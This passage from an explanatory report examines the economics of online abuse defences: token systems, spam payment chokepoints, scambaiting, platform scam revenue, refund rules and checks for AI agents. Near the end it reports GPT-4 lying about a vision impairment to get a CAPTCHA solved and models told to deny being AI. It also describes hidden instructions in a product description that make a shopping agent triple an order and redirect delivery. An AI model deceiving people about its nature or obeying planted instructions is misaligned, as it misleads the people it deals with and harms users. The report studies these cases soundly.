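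Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give everyone the same starting balance. Mozilla acknowledges that this means setting the balance for the weakest Anchor in the pool. Suppose a Moderator accepts both VPN subscriptions at $5 a month and accounts that cost 10 cents to verify by phone, and each Anchor hands out ten tokens. Attackers would choose the phone-verified accounts and pay one cent per starting balance. If a balance covers 100 pages, copying a million pages would cost $100, ten times as much as solving a $1-per-thousand CAPTCHA for every 100 pages. (The prices of the subscription and the numbers of tokens and pages are invented.)

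Visitors without tokens could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in. The Moderator would have to give those who solved a CAPTCHA a much smaller starting balance, or attackers would solve CAPTCHAs too and pay $10 instead of $100. Newcomers would then have to earn their access, much as they do in Friedman and Resnick's game.

A careless or dishonest Anchor could also flood the system with tokens, and sites would struggle to tell which Anchor was responsible. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports of which Anchor they used. The system would combine these into a score for each Anchor without exposing any individual's report.

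PACT grew out of a proposal that Trouton (2025), of Google, brought to a web-standards group for discussion in December 2025. In June 2026 Mozilla was still promising draft specifications, and the system was not yet live on 31 July, according to Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, so there are no results from real attacks. Unlinkable tokens are well tested, since Cloudflare has used an earlier kind since 2019 and the technology handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). But Mozilla says the existing systems work partly because a few companies agreed in advance who would issue and accept tokens, whereas PACT would be open to anyone.

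### Who gets left out, and who decides

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. If sites accept only credentials based on government papers, these people lose access. Adler and colleagues suggest adding issuers that rely on body scans or vouching, and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. Attackers will use these alternatives too, so sites must choose between giving undocumented people less access and letting attackers in more cheaply.

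Attestation excludes people whose devices aren't approved. Mozilla objects that widespread use of Apple's system would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. It makes a similar objection to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023 that would have let sites admit only approved browsers. In April 2026 Cloudflare proposed testing any replacement by whether anyone in the world could build their own device and browser and still reach the web. "If that property cannot hold, we should stop," it wrote, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki. PACT could pass this test in principle, because a subscription or an old account can replace an approved device. Whether it passes in practice depends on which Anchors popular sites accept.

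Body scans reach more people than passports do, but nobody can replace an iris after a leak. World says the Orb encrypts its images, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copies. Some record derived from each iris must still be kept somewhere so that the system can recognise a second enrolment. Paying people for scans also raises a worry about consent. EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans* argues that most people don't read privacy policies and couldn't understand them if they did. Kenya suspended Worldcoin, and several other countries opened investigations, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions. Their definition of the credentials doesn't require biometrics, so the objection to biometrics applies to particular issuers. Privacy Guides' *Sam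 Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) directs it at a for-profit company backed by venture capital.

Critics also fear that people will lose their anonymity. The cryptography prevents issuers and sites from tracing a credential from one site to another, but sites can still recognise visitors by their browser settings, and a dishonest site could ask for a passport on the pretext of renewing a credential. Knowing the issuer can also be revealing. If a support forum for people with a particular illness issued tokens, showing one would disclose a visit to the forum, which is why PACT would hide the Anchor's identity. Some people may keep quiet anyway, because they don't trust mathematics they can't check. Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, since sites overwhelmed by fake users could start demanding everyone's legal name.

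The issuers' power is harder to deal with. A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and an issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. *Personhood credentials* recommends audits and competing issuers, but each additional issuer a site accepts lets every person open another account and gives attackers another possible weak point to exploit. Large sites would also influence which issuers succeed, because credentials those sites reject are of little use. The title of one critique, *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026), reflects the fear that a few companies will end up deciding whom to trust.

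Sites would gain power over their own users too. If a site bans someone by mistake today, they can usually open another account, but a strict limit of one per person would prevent that. If a site with 10 million users wrongly banned one in 1,000, it would permanently exclude 10,000 people. It could hear appeals or let bans lapse after a year, but letting bans lapse would also make attackers' old credentials usable again.

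## Where else can attackers' costs be raised, and who has reason to do it?

An attacker who has paid for an account still needs somewhere to send victims and a way to collect their money. Defenders can try to raise the price of these too. The best target is whatever would take the attacker the most time and money to replace.

### From an email to a bank

On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an email with the subject line "VIAGRA Official Site". *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the businesses behind it. Someone had registered the web address through a Russian company nine days before the email was sent. The website ran on a machine in Brazil and belonged to a pharmacy business based in Russia. The payment page came from Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. The researchers ordered tablets, which arrived from Chennai in India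 ten days later.

Levchenko and colleagues collected almost a billion links from three months of spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They made over 100 purchases to find out which banks and suppliers the sellers used. They reasoned that losing a supplier costs a seller the price of a replacement plus the sales missed in the meantime.

| What the seller needs | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
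|---|---|---|
| Web address | One company had registered almost 40% of them | Under $1 in bulk, from any of about 900 companies |
| Web server | One company hosted just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies, or hijacked computers from $5 per thousand |
| Bank | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Several days or weeks |

Businesses advertised in more spam count for more in the 95% figure. The figure also depends on the assumption that each business used the same bank for all its websites, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

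There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly take on such sellers. If a seller disappears, its bank has to cover the refunds that customers claim. Banks therefore commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and the seller can lose all of it after a complaint (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012, *Priceless*).

Suppose a pharmacy sells $50,000 worth of drugs a day and keeps a fifth as profit (both figures are invented). If it loses its web address and all sales stop for ten minutes, it loses about $70, including $1 for a new address. If it loses its bank and needs two weeks to find another, it loses $140,000 in profit and may forfeit up to $900,000 that the bank was holding back. Losing the bank could therefore cost it up to about 15,000 times as much as losing the address.

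The researchers kept buying from the main businesses for another four months. Many of the businesses had changed banks by then, but only one bank was new to the study, so they evidently had few other banks to go to.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the sellers' banks would work quickly, since the sales might be legal where those banks operated. They suggested that American banks could instead block their own customers' card payments to the few banks on a blacklist. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list up to date, and updating it would take less time than a seller would need to open a new account. American card issuers had already blocked some payments for online gambling in a similar way.

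### What happened when card networks acted

In 2011 the card network Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised the fines for banks that broke them. Around the same time, brand owners gained a simpler way to complain. They could buy a counterfeit of their own product and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

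McCoy and colleagues followed 40 of the businesses selling spam-advertised goods for two years and knew which of their accounts had drawn complaints. In nearly all cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers or brand owners next bought from a seller after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
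|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies mostly made them change banks. Purchases failed no more often after complaints than after an account closed for some other reason. Changing banks was still expensive, because a seller could leave more than $1 million behind.

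The software sellers fared worse. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every business that sold pirated copies, and about each new account those businesses opened. A bank that took one on could expect another complaint almost at once. One business told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the others had closed too.

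The software company deserves only part of the credit, because one of the four banks that had served these sellers was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time. The 38% also represents only six of 16 accounts. But the sellers tried eleven new banks and still struggled, so losing one bank can't be the whole explanation. Two sellers kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and selling only other companies' software. Those companies could have complained too, but nobody had organised them.

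The pharmacies tried to identify the people making test purchases. Fourteen telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence. Real customers disliked this, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. If that happened to the pharmacy campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured, its revenue would fall from $8 to 80 cents per million messages, even though sending the emails would be no harder.

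Other sellers disguised their payments. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 the pharmacies used the correct code almost 90% of the time. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% of their payments carried the wrong code, such as the one for a grocery shop. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements tend not to last, since many banks close such accounts as soon as they learn of them, even without a complaint from a brand owner.

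Payment complaints make attackers lose far more than the defender spends, and ordinary shoppers hardly notice. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and in March 2012 one pharmacy advertiser wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". By contrast, with Microsoft's cat puzzle, honest visitors lost about 30 times as much as attackers did.

### The McColo shutdown

Defenders had earlier tried cutting spammers off from their servers. McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a Washington Post investigation, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet stopped serving it. Six botnets lost contact with the servers that controlled them, and Google (2009) measured a 70% fall in spam.

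Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found a similar drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but the remaining spam was harder to filter with simple checks. For some customers, the provider rejected any email sent to an address that didn't exist. This had stopped as many as 900,000 emails a day before the shutdown, but only about 50,000 afterwards. A company that relied on such checks would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested.

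Spam began to rise again after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). By January, Google reported that spam had grown 156% since November. If Google measured from the lowest point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the full recovery in the second half of March, four months after the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, an academic study from the same year, also found that volume had recovered, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction. If spam rose steadily over the four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam.

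A later shutdown, of the Latvian company Real Host on 1 August 2009, had a shorter effect. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that spam fell by 38% and returned to normal within a few days. Google had suspected in March that spammers were building sturdier botnets to avoid a repeat of McColo. The quick recovery fits that suspicion, but two shutdowns are too few to establish a trend.

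| Action | First effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| McColo shutdown, November 2008 | Spam fell by 70% | About four months |
| Real Host shutdown, August 2009 | Spam fell by 38% | A few days |
| Complaints against pharmacies, 2011–12 | Most accounts went out of use within 30 days | Most sellers found another bank |
| Complaints against all pirated-software sellers, from November 2011 | Many sellers closed or lost card payments | Sellers were still struggling in 2012 |

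The comparison is rough because the first two rows measure spam volume and the other two measure sellers' ability to take payment. Advertisers who promoted pirated software could also have switched to something else. McCoy and colleagues don't report whether total spam volume fell.

The software campaign was also more persistent than the shutdowns. A software seller who opened a new account soon faced another complaint, while a botnet's owner could carry on after moving to a new host. McCoy and colleagues thought this persistence was essential, and that closing accounts "here and there" would only raise sellers' costs.

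### Mule accounts and fake victims

Much of today's fraud doesn't go through card networks. In romance and marketplace scams, the victim usually sends a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, and no brand owner makes test purchases. The closest equivalent to the pharmacy's bank is the mule account. Many of these accounts belong to people who don't know they are helping criminals, such as someone who answered an ad for a job "processing payments".

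A bank can close a mule account once it has identified it, but scammers reveal the account number only when they think a victim is about to pay. Scambaiters pose as victims to get the number and report it to the bank, and the conversation also wastes the scammer's time. Volunteers used to do this by hand, but AI models can now hold many such conversations at once.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models this as a game of up to 25 turns. The scammer doesn't know whether the other party is real and revises a guess after each reply, based on how suspicious it looks. The scammer gains 100 points for a payment from a real victim, loses 5 for each turn with a fake victim, and loses 20 for giving up on a conversation. Turns with a real victim carry no penalty. A program worked out the best strategy for each side and simulated 2,000 conversations for each set of assumptions.

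With fake victims making up 30% of contacts, the scammer gained an average of 53 points from a real person and lost 32 on a fake one. Herley's condition for a profitable attack gives a rough break-even point. Real people would have to make up at least

32/(53 + 32) ≈ 38%

of contacts, so the scammer would lose money once fake victims exceeded 62%. In the simulation, profits turned negative a little earlier, between 55% and 60%, with the estimate near 58%. Scammers who expect many fakes also give up on more conversations and pay the penalty each time, which probably explains the difference.

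The 58% depends heavily on the cost of 5 points per turn. If a payment is worth $70, as in the furniture scam, 5 points is $3.50. That might be realistic for a person who types slowly, but the AI models that ran the furniture scam cost roughly half a cent per turn. If half of the real victims paid $70 and every conversation cost 1.5 cents, the scammer would make money until fake victims outnumbered real ones by about 2,300 to one. Wasting scammers' time is therefore a poor defence against scams run by cheap programs.

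Exposing mule accounts could still hurt scammers. At the 30% level, the simulated scammers revealed an account in 23% of their conversations with fake victims. A scammer who holds 1,000 conversations a day would therefore expose about 69 accounts. At the invented price of $200 per account used earlier, replacing them would cost $13,800 a day, roughly half of the $26,000 or so that the real victims would pay. This assumes that banks close every exposed account promptly and that the scammer has no cheaper source of accounts.

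Cutting the cost per turn to an eighth of its original level made the simulated scammers more careless. They stopped giving up on conversations, and the share that exposed an account rose from 22% to 32%.

The share of fake victims that hurts scammers' profits most differs from the share that uncovers the most accounts. Per 1,000 contacts, the fakes obtained 39 account numbers when they made up 10% of contacts and about 81 when they made up 45%. Beyond that, scammers became so suspicious that they abandoned most conversations before mentioning an account. The real victims they reached were no safer, since about half still paid across most of the range.

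Scammers who learned to recognise fakes perfectly cut the rate of exposure from 23% to about 2%. But if the fakes also became more lifelike, the rate could rise even as scammers improved, reaching 37% in one case. The scammers' earnings changed much less, so most of the benefit of more lifelike fakes was information for the banks.

In simulated campaigns, the scammers always ran out of mule accounts before the defenders ran out of email addresses. The simulation makes this likely by giving scammers 50 accounts and defenders 1,000 addresses. Neither side can get more, although a real gang would recruit more mules.

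Some of the model's assumptions come from an earlier scambaiting system that exchanged 18,700 messages with real scammers in over 2,600 conversations. In about 32% of the conversations that developed far enough, the scammer revealed account details, after ten turns on average. Fake victims can therefore get this information, but nobody has yet shown that deploying them reduced scammers' profits. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* also warns against treating its thresholds as forecasts.

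For fake victims to make up 58% of contacts, there would have to be about 14 of them for every ten real ones. No single bank could easily supply that many, and a bank that tried would be paying to protect its competitors' customers as well as its own.

### Who bears the cost of fraud

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs other people $20 billion and brings spammers $200 million in revenue, a ratio of about 100 to 1. If the harm fell in proportion to revenue, it would be worth spending up to $100 to eliminate each dollar of that revenue.

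Few people have a reason to spend that money. Twenty billion dollars is about $65 for each American, which is too little to justify any one person investigating a bank in Azerbaijan. The software company that pursued the pirates was unusual because it was losing its own sales. Rao and Reiley also caution that many proposals for stopping spam ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

In fraud, most of what the victim loses goes to the criminal, so the ratio must be far lower than 100 to 1, but the sums are larger. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, up from $12 billion in 2024, according to official figures quoted in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. The FBI's complaint centre received over a million complaints for the first time in 2025 and recorded $20.9 billion in losses from online crime, 26% more than the year before.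 The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

Many victims never report their losses, so the FTC estimated that the actual total for 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported figure. That is the top of its range, and it depends on guesses about unreported losses. None of these totals separates automated scams from the rest.

### When the platform earns money from scams

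A social network can raise a scammer's costs at many points, because it decides who may advertise, how many complaints it takes to close an account, and what an advertisement costs. But it earns money from each scam advertisement it sells, and it doesn't bear the victim's loss.

The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces their 2025 reports on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion clearly suspicious scam ads a day, and another document gives an estimate of about $7 billion for the yearly revenue from these ads.

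Those two figures imply that scammers paid about $1,280 per million ad views. Hiring a botnet cost a little under $80 per million emails in 2008. Scammers who pay 16 times as much must expect to make far more from each view than the pharmacy spammers made from each email, so a small charge wouldn't drive them away.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Among 100 advertisers who were each 94% likely to be scammers, this rule would leave about 94 fraudsters in business to avoid banning about six honest companies. Small advertisers could receive at least eight reports of financial fraud before Meta blocked them, and some of the biggest spenders could receive more than 500 strikes.

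Meta sells advertising space by auction, and it introduced "penalty bids" to make winning more expensive for suspicious advertisers who fell short of the 95% threshold. The charge applies to each attempt and rises with suspicion, much as in Gardner-Stephen's proposal to charge only for suspicious email. It deters scammers with thin margins, and an honest company that the software has misjudged pays more instead of being banned.

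But a penalty bid, unlike a computational puzzle, earns the defender money. Take a made-up example in which a scammer earns $3 from advertising that normally costs $1. A platform that charges $2 keeps the scammer as a customer and doubles its income from those ads, while a platform that charges $4 loses the sale. A company that cared only about revenue would charge $2. Meta says it aimed to reduce scams, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue after the change. If so, Meta did not set the penalty simply to maximize revenue.

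According to the documents, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk. In Becker's terms, the expected penalty was too small to make the offence unprofitable. Under a February 2025 document, the team responsible for vetting advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over half a year. Meta says this figure was a projection, not a hard limit.

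Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Meta's advertising in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again allowed new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms. By mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. At 2024 sales levels, the ten percentage points the team removed were worth about $1.8 billion a year to Meta.

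Like the McColo shutdown, the crackdown worked for a few months, but this time Meta stopped before the attackers had found a way around it. Meta says the team was always temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he didn't give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up reporting them. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about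 scammers' messages.

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. The documents don't show that Meta wanted the scams, but they suggest that the speed of the reduction depended partly on how much revenue Meta would lose, and that the company concentrated on countries where it expected regulators to act soon.

### Making banks and platforms pay

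Banks have a similar problem. A fraudster who empties an account with a stolen password leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar device. In an authorised payment scam, the customer makes the transfer from their usual phone, and the bank can argue that it only followed instructions. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks among the owners of Zelle, an American instant-payment service. In 2023, these banks reimbursed victims of authorised scams in 12% of cases. They reimbursed victims of unauthorised payments in 38% of cases, down from 62% in 2019.

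Suppose a bank's customers lose $100 million a year to authorised scams, and a better detection system would cost $10 million and prevent $25 million of the losses. If the bank reimburses only 12% of losses, it would save just $3 million and have no financial reason to buy the system. If it had to reimburse all losses, it would save $25 million, which is $15 million more than the system costs.

The United Kingdom adopted this approach in October 2024. Payment firms had to refund most victims of scams in which the victim authorised the payment, up to £85,000 per claim, though they could withhold the first £100. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. On a £5,000 theft, the receiving bank owes up to £2,500, which gives it a reason to find mule accounts among its own customers.

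The British rule places none of this cost on social networks, although Reuters reported that a British regulator found Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. A bank can stop a transfer just before the money leaves, but only the platform can remove the advertisement that started the scam.

In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on rules that would require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the bank for the refund. The rules cover fewer kinds of scam than the British rule, but they would give platforms a reason to act on banks' warnings. Platforms would have less reason to look for scams that nobody has reported.

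Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with maximum fines of more than A$50 million. A fine of that size would be small compared with the revenues in Meta's documents. Victims aren't guaranteed a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties. A company that met them owes nothing, so the law's effect depends on how demanding the duties are and how often the regulator enforces them.

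| Rule | Who can have to pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The victim's bank and the receiving bank, half each | After most authorised scams, up to £85,000 |
| European Union (agreed November 2025) | The victim's bank, and a platform that ignored a warning | After a scammer impersonates the bank |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms | After a company fails in its duties |

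Making banks refund scam victims burdens honest customers. A bank that has to pay these refunds will probably delay more genuine payments, and it may refuse accounts to people who resemble money mules, such as students who have just arrived in the country. Some customers may take less care, and a few may invent scams to claim refunds. The £100 deduction discourages small false claims but makes little difference to someone who claims £5,000.

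If a bank refunds the victim and changes nothing else, the scammer keeps the money and can do the same again. The share of losses that banks refund is therefore a poor measure of whether a rule deters fraud. The scammer's costs rise if the receiving bank closes mule accounts sooner. In the earlier example, a $200 account that took in $2,000 before it closed added $7 to the cost of each $70 theft. Closing the account after $500 would raise that added cost to $28.

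## Does the same reasoning apply to AI agents that pass as people?

A fraudster may use an AI agent that passes as a person to open accounts for a scam, but an ordinary customer may also use one to claim a refund through their own account. An agent may even claim to be human without being told to, because its task would otherwise fail. A website may record much the same clicks in all these cases, but different people gain and lose.

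| Agent | Who gains | Who pays | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for a fraudster | The fraudster | Victims, and sites that have to clean up | The fraudster, if anyone can find them |
| Runs a lawful errand | The user, and the company that sells the agent | Sometimes the site, which may lose advertising views or get more requests | The user, who can lose the account, and perhaps the company |
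| Poses as human on its own initiative | Whoever wanted the task done | The person it deceives | The company that trained or deployed it, though nobody there ordered the lie |

The same reasoning applies to a fraudster's agent, because it replaces a hired typist. An agent running a lawful errand is different because it could disclose that it is software. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how the site treats agents that identify themselves.

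### The access gap

A declared agent is one that identifies itself as software to the service it uses. Let H be the average value of a task to the agent's operator if the agent passes as human, and D the value if it declares itself. Let K be the full cost of posing, including what the operator can expect to lose by getting caught. Posing pays when

H − D > K

The left side is the access gap, the difference between what a service lets people do and what it lets declared agents do. Puzzles, fees and credentials raise K. A service can also raise D by letting declared agents do more.

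Suppose an agent reorders household goods from an online shop and saves its user $2 worth of time with each successful order (all the figures in this example are invented). The shop blocks most declared agents, so only 20% of their orders succeed, compared with 95% for an agent that passes as a customer. An attempted order is then worth an average of $1.90 to an agent that passes as a customer (H) and 40 cents to one that declares itself (D), a gap of $1.50. Solving a CAPTCHA costs at most half a cent, so the shop would have to make posing about 300 times as expensive to remove the incentive.

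Suppose the shop instead lets declared agents in, and 90% of their orders succeed. D rises to $1.80 and the gap shrinks to ten cents. If posing carries a 3% chance of losing a customer account worth $5 to its owner, the expected loss is 15 cents, more than the gap. That risk would not have deterred posing when the gap was $1.50. The shop could charge declared agents four cents per order without making posing worthwhile.

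Fraudsters won't accept this offer. No shop would knowingly serve an agent using stolen cards, so D is close to zero for them however well the shop treats other agents. Better access for lawful agents can still make fraud easier to stop. If 900 of every 1,000 undeclared automated visits are lawful and the rest are fraud, blocking them all turns away nine lawful visits for every fraudulent one. If 800 of the lawful agents start declaring themselves, blocking the remaining 200 undeclared visits turns away only one lawful visit for every fraudulent one.

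Some services can't make declaring itself as worthwhile for an agent as posing as a person. A researcher who pays for human opinions has no use for a declared agent's answers, and dating sites and public votes have no use for declared agents either. These services can only raise the cost of posing.

Others could close it but don't want to. Perplexity, an AI company, sells an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon accused the company of disguising the agent's visits as ordinary browsing. A court banned the agent from buying there, but a federal appeals court lifted the ban in August 2026. The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*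 that the court reached this view because the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

The court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place in September, but the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so Amazon may still win on other grounds. For now the ruling probably lowers K for companies like Perplexity by removing one legal risk. It doesn't raise D, since a shop can still try to block agents that declare themselves.

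### Errands through a real person's account

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager, and that OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses.

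OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

It is hard to say whether a human or a bot made that request. A real customer owns the account, bought the television and approved the claim, while software found the lower price and did the paperwork. The request would pass a phone check because the phone is genuine. The shop would learn more by asking whether the customer authorised the agent to make this claim, and who is responsible if the claim is false.

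Judy Winn, head of security at the payments company Peach Payments, makes a similar argument in Davison (2026), *'Prove you're human' is the wrong security question in agentic commerce*. She thinks an agent should have to prove that it is authorised and acting within the limits its user set. She also describes an attack that no test for humans would catch. The customer, account and card are all genuine, but someone has hidden instructions in a product description, and a legitimate agent reads them, triples the order and changes the delivery address.

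Having to make requests themselves has also limited how much people ask for. Suppose 100,000 customers each qualify for a $10 price-match refund, but only 5% claim it, so the policy costs the shop $50,000. If agents claim for everyone, it costs $1 million, although every claim is honest. The shop could make its policy less generous or cap the claims per customer, much as PACT would cap a visitor's requests without checking who is clicking. It could also make the form awkward for software, but that would widen the access gap and give honest customers a reason to have their agents pose as people.

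### Signed requests

An agent that wants to declare itself needs a way to prove where it comes from. Any program can copy the name that a search engine's crawler gives, and internet addresses change hands. The protocol called Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signature. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed place on its own website.
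2. The agent signs each request it sends. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and includes an expiry time, so a thief can't use a copied signature on another site or much later.
3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and then decides whether to allow, limit, charge or block the agent.

The draft standard recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check for reused signatures. If someone steals the private key, the company that owns it can only take the public key off its website, and other sites will keep trusting the stolen key until they refresh their copies.

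Signatures let a site charge for access by identifying whom to bill. Cloudflare began accepting them in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, the day it started testing a system that charges crawlers for pages. A working group of the internet's main standards body adopted the signing protocol on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some. According to HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent is one of the few automated clients that identify themselves this way.

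A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's key. It doesn't show which customer sent the agent, whether that customer agreed to the purchase, or whether the purchase is honest. A missing signature shows even less, because neither people nor agents posing as people sign their requests.

A valid signature also doesn't make the signer trustworthy. In the spam trade that Levchenko and colleagues studied, a new web address cost under a dollar. A fraudster could publish a key on one and sign every request correctly. Sites will therefore tend to trust names they already know, and new companies will face the same distrust as the newcomers Friedman and Resnick describe.

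A well-known company has more to lose if its agents cause trouble. A site could block all of OpenAI's signed agents at once, so OpenAI has a reason to stop customers who abuse them. Being blocked by Amazon would hurt OpenAI more than being blocked by a small shop.

AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* presents signing as a remedy for CAPTCHAs that stop agents in the middle of a task. Signing works only on sites that agree to let signed agents through. If it only made agents easier to block, it would lower D and reward those who don't sign.

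### Proof that a model took part

Services built for agents have the opposite problem of simple scripts posing as agents. A script can send junk for almost nothing because it doesn't spend tokens on every decision, as an agent does. The test in *Proof-of-Agentness*, published in October 2026, therefore checks for evidence that a language model took part in an interaction, meaning that the model's output helped to interpret information, choose an action or write a response.

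The service's software generates a set of fictional facts, a report of roughly 800 words containing them, and a question about the report. It can calculate the answer directly from the facts it generated. Setting the question and checking the response takes about a third of a millisecond.

Eight language models each answered 100 questions and got 96.5% right overall; the weakest model got 85%. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4%. If errors are independent, requiring three correct answers in a row, as with the moving-dot puzzles, would let through about 1% of the better script's attempts and 90% of the models'. A script written for this particular test might do much better, especially if its author learned the templates behind the reports.

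Each question used 1,647 tokens on average. At the 50 cents per million tokens assumed earlier for browser agents, that costs about 0.08 cents, slightly less than the price of a solved CAPTCHA. The effect on abuse depends on how many actions one check covers.

| One check for every | Cost per million actions |
|---|---|
| action | $824 |
| 100 actions | $8.24 |
| 10,000 actions | 8 cents |

With one check per 100 actions, passing the checks would cost a spammer slightly more than the $8 that a million pharmacy emails earned. With one check per 10,000 actions, the cost would be negligible, because the spammer could use a model to pass the check and a script for the other actions.

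*Proof-of-Agentness* also tests whether a site can recognise agents from their behaviour, without asking them anything. In visits to a test shop, four classifiers sorted people, scripts and agents correctly 95.8% of the time on average. They sometimes confused scripts with agents but never misclassified a person. But only 24 of the 600 visits in the final test came from people, all from the same four participants, so the classifiers could still misclassify many members of the public.

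Passing the question test shows that a model probably helped with the answer, but not who runs the model or why. A fraudster's agent can pass as easily as an honest one. Web Bot Auth shows which company vouched for a request, but a script can sign requests without any model behind it. A service that used both checks would still have to find out whether the user had agreed to the request.

### Agents that have claimed to be human

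OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the best-known case, which comes from a test before the model's release in March 2023. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model ask a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and said it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

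The testers had set up the task and helped the model with it, so the case shows that GPT-4 could invent a useful lie, but not that it would have looked for someone to lie to on its own. Hiring a person was also a poor bargain, since a CAPTCHA-solving service would have charged a fraction of a cent.

In other tests, researchers told the model to be human. Gressel and colleagues gave three models the persona from their romance-scam experiment and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI, so the true disclosure rate under those instructions is probably below 1%. The models were following their operator's instructions, and in a real scam the operator would collect the money.

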